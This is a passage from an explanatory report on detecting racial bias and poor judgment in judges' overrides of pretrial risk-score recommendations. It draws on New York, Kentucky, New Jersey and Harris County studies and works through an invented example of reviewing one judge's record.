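The judge holds Black defendants to a stricter standard than white defendants, even though the Black defendants she released committed more misconduct on average. The average for white defendants is low because many of them were so low-risk that no judge would have considered jailing them. A reviewer who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that she was more lenient with Black defendants.

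Researchers can't determine a defendant's exact risk from court records, so they look for marginal defendants by comparing judges with similar caseloads. Suppose a lenient judge releases 50 more white defendants than a strict colleague, with 15 more cases of misconduct among white defendants. She also releases 70 more Black defendants, with 14 more cases among Black defendants. The misconduct rate among the extra releases is 30% for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants, which suggests that these judges require Black defendants to be lower risk than white defendants before releasing them. The calculation is reliable only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

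To test overrides for racial bias, a reviewer would compare the misconduct rates of marginal Black and white defendants separately for each recommendation. Among people recommended for release, a lower rate for marginal Black defendants would suggest that harsh overrides are biased against them. Among people recommended for detention, it would suggest that judges grant lenient overrides to white defendants at risk levels where they detain Black defendants.

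A judge can pass the outcome test and still discriminate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that the test can detect racial hostility and false stereotypes, but not accurate statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race to predict risk and is right on average. Such a judge could apply the same cutoff to each group's estimated risk, so her marginal releases would have equal misconduct rates across racial groups. The law forbids this use of race even if it improves her predictions.

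### Comparing people who would have behaved the same way

To include statistical discrimination in their measure as well, Arnold and colleagues ask whether a judge releases white and Black defendants at different rates when those defendants would have behaved the same way if released. The idea comes from the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever its purpose. The competing doctrine, disparate treatment, requires proof of intent. In a 1971 disparate impact case, the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance.

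Besides the court's own records, a researcher needs only the average risk for each racial group. Arnold and colleagues estimate it by extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. This is the same method used for the mid-Atlantic city, but applied separately to Black and white defendants.

The following numbers are invented.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
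| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 200 | 250 |
| Released by the judge | 800 | 740 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 120 | 140 |
| Share released of those who would commit misconduct | 60% | 56% |
| Share released of those who would not | 85% | 80% |

The last two rows follow from the others. For example, the judge released 120 of the 200 white defendants who would commit misconduct, which is 60%. She also released 680 of the 800 who would not, which is 85%. The racial gap is 4 points among people who would commit misconduct and 5 points among people who would not. The two are then averaged according to how common each type of person is:

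unwarranted gap = (1 − μ) × gap among people who would not commit misconduct + μ × gap among people who would

Here μ is the average risk for all defendants, 22.5%, so the result is 0.775 × 5 + 0.225 × 4, or about 4.8 points. The simple difference in release rates is 6 points, and the remaining 1.2 points reflect the higher average risk of Black defendants in this example.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 New York City cases decided by 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. About 4.2 points of that gap, or 62%, remained among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of judges had an unwarranted gap against Black defendants. This gap tended to be larger among stricter judges, longer-serving judges, and judges who saw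 fewer Black defendants.

The last finding, from New York, is compatible with the Kentucky finding that judges with more Black defendants followed lenient recommendations less, though the two seem to conflict. The New York finding concerns how differently a judge treats Black and white defendants, and a judge could be harsh toward everyone in her court, which is what the Kentucky finding concerns, without treating the two groups differently.

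When Arnold and colleagues also controlled for facts such as criminal history and type of crime, the unwarranted gap shrank by 17%, to about 3.5 points. They think the smaller figure is a misleading measure of disparate impact, because giving too much weight to criminal history is one way a judge can disadvantage Black defendants. Their argument also applies to the warrants in the earlier example.

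Courts that monitor raw gaps in release rates can overcorrect. When Arnold and colleagues simulated giving judges quotas to close the gap, quotas based on their estimates of the unwarranted gap almost eliminated discrimination, while quotas based on the raw gap could lead to slight discrimination against white defendants.

### Whether equal treatment at equal risk can fail this test

Disparate impact, as defined in that study, is broader than bias as defined here, and can include the decisions of a judge who ignores race and predicts risk accurately. Suppose 80% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants have a 10% risk, and the rest of each group have a 40% risk. A judge who knows these risks and jails everyone above 20% will release 80% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants. By the formula above, almost 9 points of the 10-point gap count as unwarranted.

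This happens because most people with a 40% risk would not commit misconduct. The judge jails them all, and a larger share of Black defendants are in that group, so she also jails more Black defendants who would have behaved well. She treats everyone with the same risk alike, but she still treats some defendants differently from others who would have behaved the same way. No judge could avoid this entirely without knowing how each defendant would behave.

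Some readers will therefore think that the 62% overstates how much judges were at fault. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such a gap would probably be necessary to win a disparate-impact case but might not be sufficient, since a court could ask whether another way of deciding would achieve similar results with less disparity. They also modeled judges' decisions in more detail and found evidence that both racial bias and statistical discrimination contributed to the gap, so differences in average risk do not explain all of it. That conclusion requires stronger assumptions about how judges decide than the 62% does.

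The study also measured releases rather than overrides. The judges saw a recommendation from a six-item checklist, an older tool than the one in the 2021–2023 study. The researchers did not separate cases by the checklist's recommendation. Doing so would show whether the unwarranted gap came from harsh overrides, lenient overrides or the recommendations themselves.

### When the score means different things for different groups

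A score can be unfair to a racial group without using race, because the facts it uses may reflect unequal policing or may predict behaviour less well for that group. Suppose that among people with the same score, 20% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants would commit misconduct if released. A judge who makes harsh overrides equally often for both groups is jailing safer Black defendants as readily as riskier white ones. A fair judge would make fewer harsh overrides and more lenient ones for Black defendants, but a reviewer who only compared override rates at the same score would wrongly conclude that she favoured them.

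If the score understated Black defendants' risk, a judge who corrected for that would seem biased against them. A reviewer should therefore check whether defendants of different races with the same score have similar outcomes, although the check can cover only those whom judges released.

New York's tool looks reasonably good in this respect. Critics have accused other tools of classifying too many Black and Hispanic people as high-risk, but Data Collaborative for Justice points out that those tools predict new arrests, while New York's predicts court attendance. It also cites research that found no statistical association between race and court attendance in the city. This suggests that Black and white people with the same recommendation are about equally likely to return to court, which strengthens the case that the city's gap in harsh overrides is unfair.

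In tests that use arrests, unequal policing can also make some of a judge's bias against Black people look like an accurate response to danger. Arnold and colleagues emphasise that even if their measure showed no gap, bail decisions could still reflect discrimination by police or in housing and employment. Their main finding held when they repeated the analysis using only missed court dates.

### Which patterns support a finding of bias

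| Pattern in the records | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Judges make more harsh overrides, or fewer lenient ones, for one group with the same recommendation | Reason to investigate; scores and charges may differ |
| The gap remains under the same judge at the same exact score and for closely similar charges | Strong evidence of bias, if the score is equally accurate for both groups |
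| The gap disappears after controlling for facts the score already uses | No clearance for the judge; she may be counting those facts twice |
| The gap exists across a state but not within any judge's caseload | Unequal treatment by the system, but little evidence against a particular judge |
| Released people in one group have a higher average misconduct rate | Nothing about bias by itself |
| Marginal releases in one group have a lower misconduct rate | Strong evidence that judges hold that group to a stricter standard |
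| Marginal releases have equal misconduct rates | No sign of hostility or false stereotypes, but judges may still use race as a clue to risk |
| Judges release people who would have behaved the same way at different rates | Disparate impact, which can arise without bias in the narrower sense |

Most of these tests require far more cases than one judge hears in a year. Suppose a judge has 200 Black and 100 white defendants with recommendations to release, and overrides the recommendation for 35% of the Black defendants and 25% of the white defendants. Chance alone would typically move the difference by 5 to 6 points, so a 10-point gap could occur without any bias. The same gap in ten times as many cases would be very hard to attribute to chance, although the reviewer would still have to rule out differences in scores and charges as the cause.

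## Reading the reasons and reviewing a judge's record

A judge's stated reason can sometimes show whether a single override was proper, while outcomes could show this only over thousands of cases. If the judge who jailed Dale, the invented shoplifter, wrote that he needed to learn a lesson, a reviewer could tell without statistics that she had gone outside the law, because bail is not a punishment. Most reasons are harder to assess, and the same reason can mean different things for harsh and lenient overrides.

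| Reason the judge gives | Harsh override | Lenient override |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact the score lacks | Discretion, if the fact predicts misconduct (he threatened a witness) | Discretion, if the fact predicts good conduct (his sister will drive him to court) |
| A fact the score has already counted | Usually error, and bias if it leads to more overrides for one group at the same risk | Usually error, with the same possibility of bias |
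| A lawful aim other than risk | Rare, because the law seldom allows detention for anything but risk | Discretion (jail could not care for her properly) |
| An unlawful aim | Outside the judge's discretion, however good her prediction | Outside the judge's discretion (he is a friend's son) |
| No reason | Unclassifiable, and possibly a breach of a duty to explain | The same |

In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), the New Jersey Appellate Division lists facts that the PSA leaves out, including a juvenile record, charges in other states and gang membership. But a fact that the score omits isn't necessarily useful. An out-of-state address, which the mid-Atlantic city's score left out, predicted very little there. A reviewer can check whether such a fact is predictive by pooling the cases of every judge in the court and comparing outcomes for released people who have the same score, with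 and without the fact.

It can also be hard to tell whether a score already includes a fact the judge cites. The PSA counts a felony conviction but not how long ago it happened, so a judge who releases a man because his only felony is thirty years old is using information the score leaves out.

The answer also depends on where the recommendation came from. In a 2023 appeal that New Jersey Courts published, a judge had released a defendant accused of pointing a gun at several people, despite a recommendation against release. The judge cited the defendant's low PSA scores and lack of a violence flag or pending charges. With scores that low, the recommendation presumably came from the charge, so the judge was using the scores to override a rule about charges. The same reasons would be poor ones for departing from a recommendation based on the scores. The judge's finding that the risk of danger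 was high is harder to explain.

Lawful aims other than risk usually favour release. In a 2017 case, also from New Jersey Courts, a judge refused to detain a woman with several missed hearings because she was eight weeks pregnant and a jail might struggle to care for her. The judge described this as a small gap in the prosecution's evidence, but the pregnancy made detention more harmful without making her more likely to return to court. In the cutoff formula, that added harm raised the level of risk the judge would accept.

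A stated reason may not be the real one. Some legal scholars believe that judges decide by intuition and find the arguments afterwards. A reviewer can test a reason by checking how the judge treated other defendants to whom it applied. If a judge says she jailed a man because he had no telephone, but she released most of the other people without one, something else probably led her to jail him.

### What judges say about their overrides

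For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. The "override" in the title refers to a judge's careful reasoning overruling her own first hunch, which the researchers hope a score will encourage. All the judges found some value in the tool, but those who liked it most tended to recommend it for less experienced colleagues and to treat it as confirming what they had already decided.

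The judges' reasons for harsh overrides were mostly facts that the PSA lacks. One judge mentioned weapons charges and known mental illness. Several wanted more information in domestic violence cases, such as the victim's statement and whether the victim was afraid. The example of lenient overrides involved people who are repeatedly arrested for public nuisance. They score as very high risk because they often miss court, but one judge thought that jailing them was counterproductive. She may have been right about the policy while accepting the prediction, in which case her overrides reflected a different cutoff for jailing people.

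Another judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. No data supported these figures, and the Dane County trial found no significant improvement when its judge saw the score.

The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the study that found judges citing scores selectively. One, given the pseudonym Judge Garcia, described overriding scores in both directions. She dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a defence lawyer to jail a man with a low score who had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine.

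No single cutoff on the score could explain both decisions, but each has an understandable reason. Any new offence by the first defendant was likely to be minor, and the score did not account for the second defendant's weapon. The court's records might show whether the weapon made him more likely to be arrested again, which the judge cannot determine from her moral view of such guns.

Judges also cited scores to support release. One judge, whom the study calls Hall, admitted using a low score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. When a score was inconvenient, judges would begin with "despite the" score and add a routine remark about the case. A reviewer who finds the same phrase in dozens of orders should count those orders as giving no reason.

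Both studies rely mainly on what judges said about themselves, and neither measured how well the judges' overrides predicted misconduct. The interviews are good evidence of which facts judges look for, but weak evidence that they weigh those facts correctly.

### Decisions that fit no simple rule in Harris County

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and inferred judges' rules from their decisions. They studied magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a 2019 court settlement, most people arrested there for misdemeanours have gone home without a bail hearing. The magistrates hear the more serious cases and choose between a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, and a secured bond, which does.

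The researchers started with 531,921 cases from 2020 to 2025. After they removed duplicates, cases without a hearing and cases with missing facts, 22,361 remained. Magistrates had granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them. Three of the 24 magistrates had too few cases to analyse, which left 21.

For each magistrate, the researchers used a computer to search for small decision trees that reproduced her rulings. A decision tree makes a prediction from a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and whether he has more than one earlier warrant. Many trees can fit a magistrate's record about equally well, so the researchers kept all the good ones, up to 1,188 for one magistrate. They called a decision "unexplainable" if every one of these trees predicted it incorrectly.

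About 18% of all decisions were unexplainable, and the share for individual magistrates ranged from 2% to 33%. The researchers then read the forms on which magistrates had written their reasons in 100 of these cases. Every one had an explanation of one of three kinds:

- **An error on the form.** In one case, the database recorded a personal bond, but someone had ticked the boxes for both types of bond and the written comments argued against a personal one.
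- **Information from outside the county.** One defendant said that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted a personal bond.
- **A detail that the database lacks.** Two men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. Only the first received a personal bond.

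Someone who had only the database might have called these decisions arbitrary. A reviewer who finds that a fifth of a judge's overrides make no sense should therefore read the files before blaming the judge, because the problem may be in the data.

But "a detail that the database lacks" is such a broad category that almost any case could fit it. Finding a striking detail in an odd decision proves little if the forms for ordinary decisions contain just as many. Reading 100 ordinary forms in the same way would test whether they do. Even if the researchers had picked the 100 cases at random, about 3% of the roughly 4,000 unexplainable decisions could still have had some other cause. A detail can also explain a decision without justifying it. The study has no data on misconduct, so it cannot show whether the magistrates' extra information improved their predictions. In the mid-Atlantic city,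 both skilled and unskilled judges had private information.

Manchanda and colleagues set aside the unexplainable decisions and fitted one small decision tree to the rest of each magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of these remaining decisions. For a magistrate with the average share of unexplainable decisions, that 85% is only about 70% of her full record. A rule that always refused a personal bond would have matched 82.5% of the decisions in the full data, so a high match rate is impressive only if the tree predicts both grants and refusals well. Some trees did, including one that was right about 92% of the time overall and 93% when grants and refusals counted equally.

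The magistrates' rules differed greatly. When the researchers compared pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate decided both the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the method, since removing decisions that broke a magistrate's own pattern makes her look more consistent. Age was an important predictor for all 21 magistrates, and being African American was among the top 15 predictors for 12 of them. That would be a good reason to test those 12 magistrates' records for bias, though it doesn't prove that they considered race, because race can stand in for facts missing from the database.

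The study concerns departures from a magistrate's own pattern, not from a risk score, and the two can be unrelated. A magistrate who required cash from everyone under 25, whatever their score, would make many harsh overrides but no unexplainable decisions. Another who usually followed a score's recommendations might make a few unexplainable decisions, and those could be her best-informed overrides.

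### Legal duties to explain a departure

Manchanda and colleagues could investigate odd decisions only because Harris County asks magistrates to give their reasons on a form, whether they grant or refuse a personal bond. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges needed to say only a few words to an officer.

New Jersey gives judges separate duties for the two kinds of override. Under a 2014 state act, the court must consider the risk assessment and its recommendations before any release decision. If a judge's order on release or its conditions goes against a recommendation, she must explain why "in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release", according to the *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes*. That wording has been in the law since the original act.

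This covers lenient overrides and conditions that are tougher or milder than recommended. It does not cover harsh overrides, because a judge who detains someone issues no document authorising release. A different section, *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), requires written findings and reasons in every detention order, but it does not require the judge to mention that she is departing from a recommendation. A researcher who wants to know why judges reject recommendations to release would therefore have to match the detention orders to the scores.

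The case of C.W. shows what the duty to explain can achieve. Prosecutors charged him at age 20 with attempting to sexually assault a child. His scores were very low, 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest, but the recommendation was against release. The PSA does not count his juvenile record for attempted sexual assault, his two probation violations or the three years of confinement a court ordered after them. The trial judge released him to home detention with electronic monitoring, citing his ties to the area, his job prospects and his lack of missed hearings.

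The New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the judge to explain the departure in writing. The judge's statement repeated the low scores but did not discuss the recommendation. The appeal judges then sent the case back for reconsideration, without ruling that the man should be jailed. They noted that his low scores were weak evidence because he had been locked up and had little chance to miss court. His lawyers had argued that the charge alone triggered the recommendation, but the appeal judges held that a trial judge must explain a departure even from an automatic recommendation. About ten weeks later, in *State v. Baker* (2017), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent back another lenient override because it lacked a written explanation.

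Following a recommendation can also require a reason. In *State v. Mercedes*, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a recommendation against release based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, with two exceptions. The courts then let some defendants ask for a new decision if the judge had relied solely on such a recommendation. According to a directive from New Jersey Courts, orders that clearly gave several reasons were not eligible. That rule is sensible, but it gives a cautious judge an incentive to list as many reasons as she can, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered.

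### A review of one judge's 500 cases

This example reviews the record of an invented judge, Judge Ellis. Her court has no money bail and assigns cases by rota. Its rules recommend detention for scores of 5 and 6, because officials decided to accept a risk of up to 35%. The court has estimated the risk at each score by comparing its judges, and no officer changes the recommendation before she sees it.

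| Score | Defendants | Estimated risk of misconduct | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 110 | 10% | 98 | 12 |
| 3 | 100 | 17% | 85 | 15 |
| 4 | 90 | 27% | 65 | 25 |
| 5 | 60 | 38% | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 48% | 10 | 30 |

The judge detained 60 of the 400 people recommended for release, a harsh override rate of 15%. She released 40 of the 100 recommended for detention, a lenient override rate of 40%.

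Any single risk-score cutoff would contradict at least 100 of the judge's decisions, the same as her total number of overrides. A different tolerance of risk therefore does not explain her overrides. Using separate cutoffs for violent and other charges reduces the contradictions only to 90.

**Missing outcomes.** Of the 340 people she released as recommended, 51 committed misconduct. The court's estimates imply that about 57 of all 400 would have done so if released, which leaves 6 of the 60 she jailed, or 10%. If she had simply been stricter and jailed 60 people with a score of 4, the rate among those jailed would have been about 27%. But chance and error in the court's estimates would typically move that 6 by about eight people, so the true number could be from 0 to about 22, or 37%.

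The judge released 40 people by lenient override, and 12 of them (30%) committed misconduct. Their scores predicted about 16 (40%). She may have picked out the safer people, but with so few cases their underlying risk could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%, which includes the predicted 40%.

**Accuracy.** Of the 380 people she released, 63 (16.6%) committed misconduct. The estimated rate would have been 13.7% if the court had released the 380 people with the lowest scores. Her rate was 2.9 percentage points higher, but the typical error in that difference is about 2 points, so her true result could be anywhere from one point better than the score's to seven points worse.

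The estimated risk is 27% at a score of 4 and 38% at a score of 5, so the recommendation changes at the point set by the officials' policy. The matrix is not too harsh, and its recommendations deserved serious attention.

Of the 400 people recommended for release, 200 were Black and 200 were white, and the two groups had similar risk scores. The judge jailed 36 of the Black defendants (18%) and 24 of the white defendants (12%). Chance alone would typically produce a gap of 3 to 4 percentage points, so this 6-point gap is a reason to look further but not proof of bias.

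**Reasons.** Her orders give these reasons:

| Reason | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact the score lacks | 12 | 16 |
| Unstable address | 20 | 0 |
| Fact the score had already counted | 14 | 10 |
| Lawful aim other than risk | 0 | 6 |
| Refusal to admit guilt | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing but a stock phrase | 10 | 8 |

Fifty of the people recommended for release had an unstable address, and she jailed 20 of them, or 40%. She jailed only 11% of the others, so she does seem to act on this reason. But in records from the whole court, people with unstable addresses commit misconduct about as often as others with the same score, so she was giving weight to a fact that did not help her predict misconduct.

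Of the 50 people, 35 were Black and 15 were white, and she jailed 40% of each group. This habit accounts for 8 of the 12 additional Black defendants in jail. She applied it evenly, but it still counts as bias, like the double-counting of warrants in the earlier example.

Taken together, her harsh overrides were probably errors, because 34 of the 60 rest on an uninformative address or on facts that the score had already counted, and 20 of the 60 concern people with the two lowest scores. The outcomes alone could not show this, since the range of 0% to 37% includes the 27% that a merely stricter judge would have achieved. The 12 that rest on a relevant fact count as discretion unless further evidence shows otherwise. The four based on a defendant's refusal to admit guilt are outside the law. The ten with only a stock phrase should stay unclassified until someone has read the files, as the Harris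 County study suggests.

Her lenient overrides look mostly like discretion. More than half have a good reason, and the observed misconduct rate among the people released is below the officials' 35% limit. But a reviewer should not call her skilled at choosing whom to release, because a few more arrests would have pushed the rate above it.

### What a court can do about poor overrides

The mildest response is to tell judges what happened after their decisions. DeMichele and colleagues recommend regular exchanges between researchers and judges. The judges they interviewed wanted local figures on the accuracy of the tool and of their own intuition, and one preferred to see how often people with a given score succeed. DeMichele and colleagues did not test whether such feedback improves decisions.

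Badly designed feedback could make judges harsher. If Judge Ellis received only a list of people she had released who were later arrested, she would see 63 failures and no mistaken detentions. She would learn more from a report showing that 317 others had neither missed court nor been arrested again, and that unstable addresses had not predicted misconduct among people her colleagues released. That report would draw on the whole court's cases, so it would be much more reliable than any estimate of her own accuracy.

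A court could also use small decision trees like those from Harris County to alert a judge when she is about to depart from her usual pattern. In the mid-Atlantic city, such departures accounted for most of the weaker judges' shortfall. The court should ask her for a reason but not block the decision, because the departure may rest on a fact missing from the data.

There is a stronger case for reviewing harsh overrides than lenient ones, because a mistaken detention stays hidden and keeps the defendant in jail until somebody reconsiders it. New Jersey partly recognises this difference by giving defendants a right to a quick appeal against detention, while requiring prosecutors to get the appeal court's permission to challenge a release. But appeal judges usually intervene only if the trial judge abused her discretion or misapplied the law, so an appeal is a poor way to correct an ordinary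 error of prediction.

Appeals can also correct a judge who follows a score too readily. *Arguing the Algorithm* (Adler, Picard and Flood, 2020) reports a New Jersey public defender's account of a visiting judge who jailed a man because of his high score. The judge had ignored the defence's evidence that he had a job and had never faced a felony charge. The appeal court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge.

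Reviewing every harsh override could overwhelm a court. According to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of people with low or moderate risk, so nearly two-thirds of those cases would need a second hearing. A court could start with the lowest scores, where mistakes are easiest to recognise. In Judge Ellis's court, reviewing detentions with a score of 1 or 2 would cover 20 of her 60 harsh overrides.

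The second judge would need a clear test to apply, such as whether the order includes a relevant fact missing from the score. Otherwise, if judges elsewhere disagree as much as Harris County's magistrates seem to, the result of the review would depend mostly on which judge the defendant happened to get.

Tighter rules for weak performers are the hardest response to justify, because a court cannot reliably identify who they are. If a court had 40 judges who were all exactly as accurate as the score and each heard 500 cases, about three would look at least as bad as Judge Ellis by luck alone. To reduce the typical error from 2 points to half a point, Judge Ellis would have to release about 6,000 people, sixteen times as many as she did. By then her habits, the local police and the law might all have changed.

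Judges selected for a bad year tend to look better the next year, whether or not anyone intervenes, because part of the bad year was chance. A court that restricted them could easily mistake the improvement for an effect of its new rule. A sanction based on misconduct among released people would also reward the wrong behaviour, since a judge who fears the sanction can reduce that misconduct by jailing more people.

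If the court sets a rule for every judge, it doesn't have to identify the weak ones. It could require a specific written reason for detaining anyone with a score of 1 or 2, and could tell all its judges to stop treating an unstable address as a sign of risk. An appeal court can reverse each of Judge Ellis's four detentions for refusing to admit guilt based on the reason she wrote down, without a new rule or more data.
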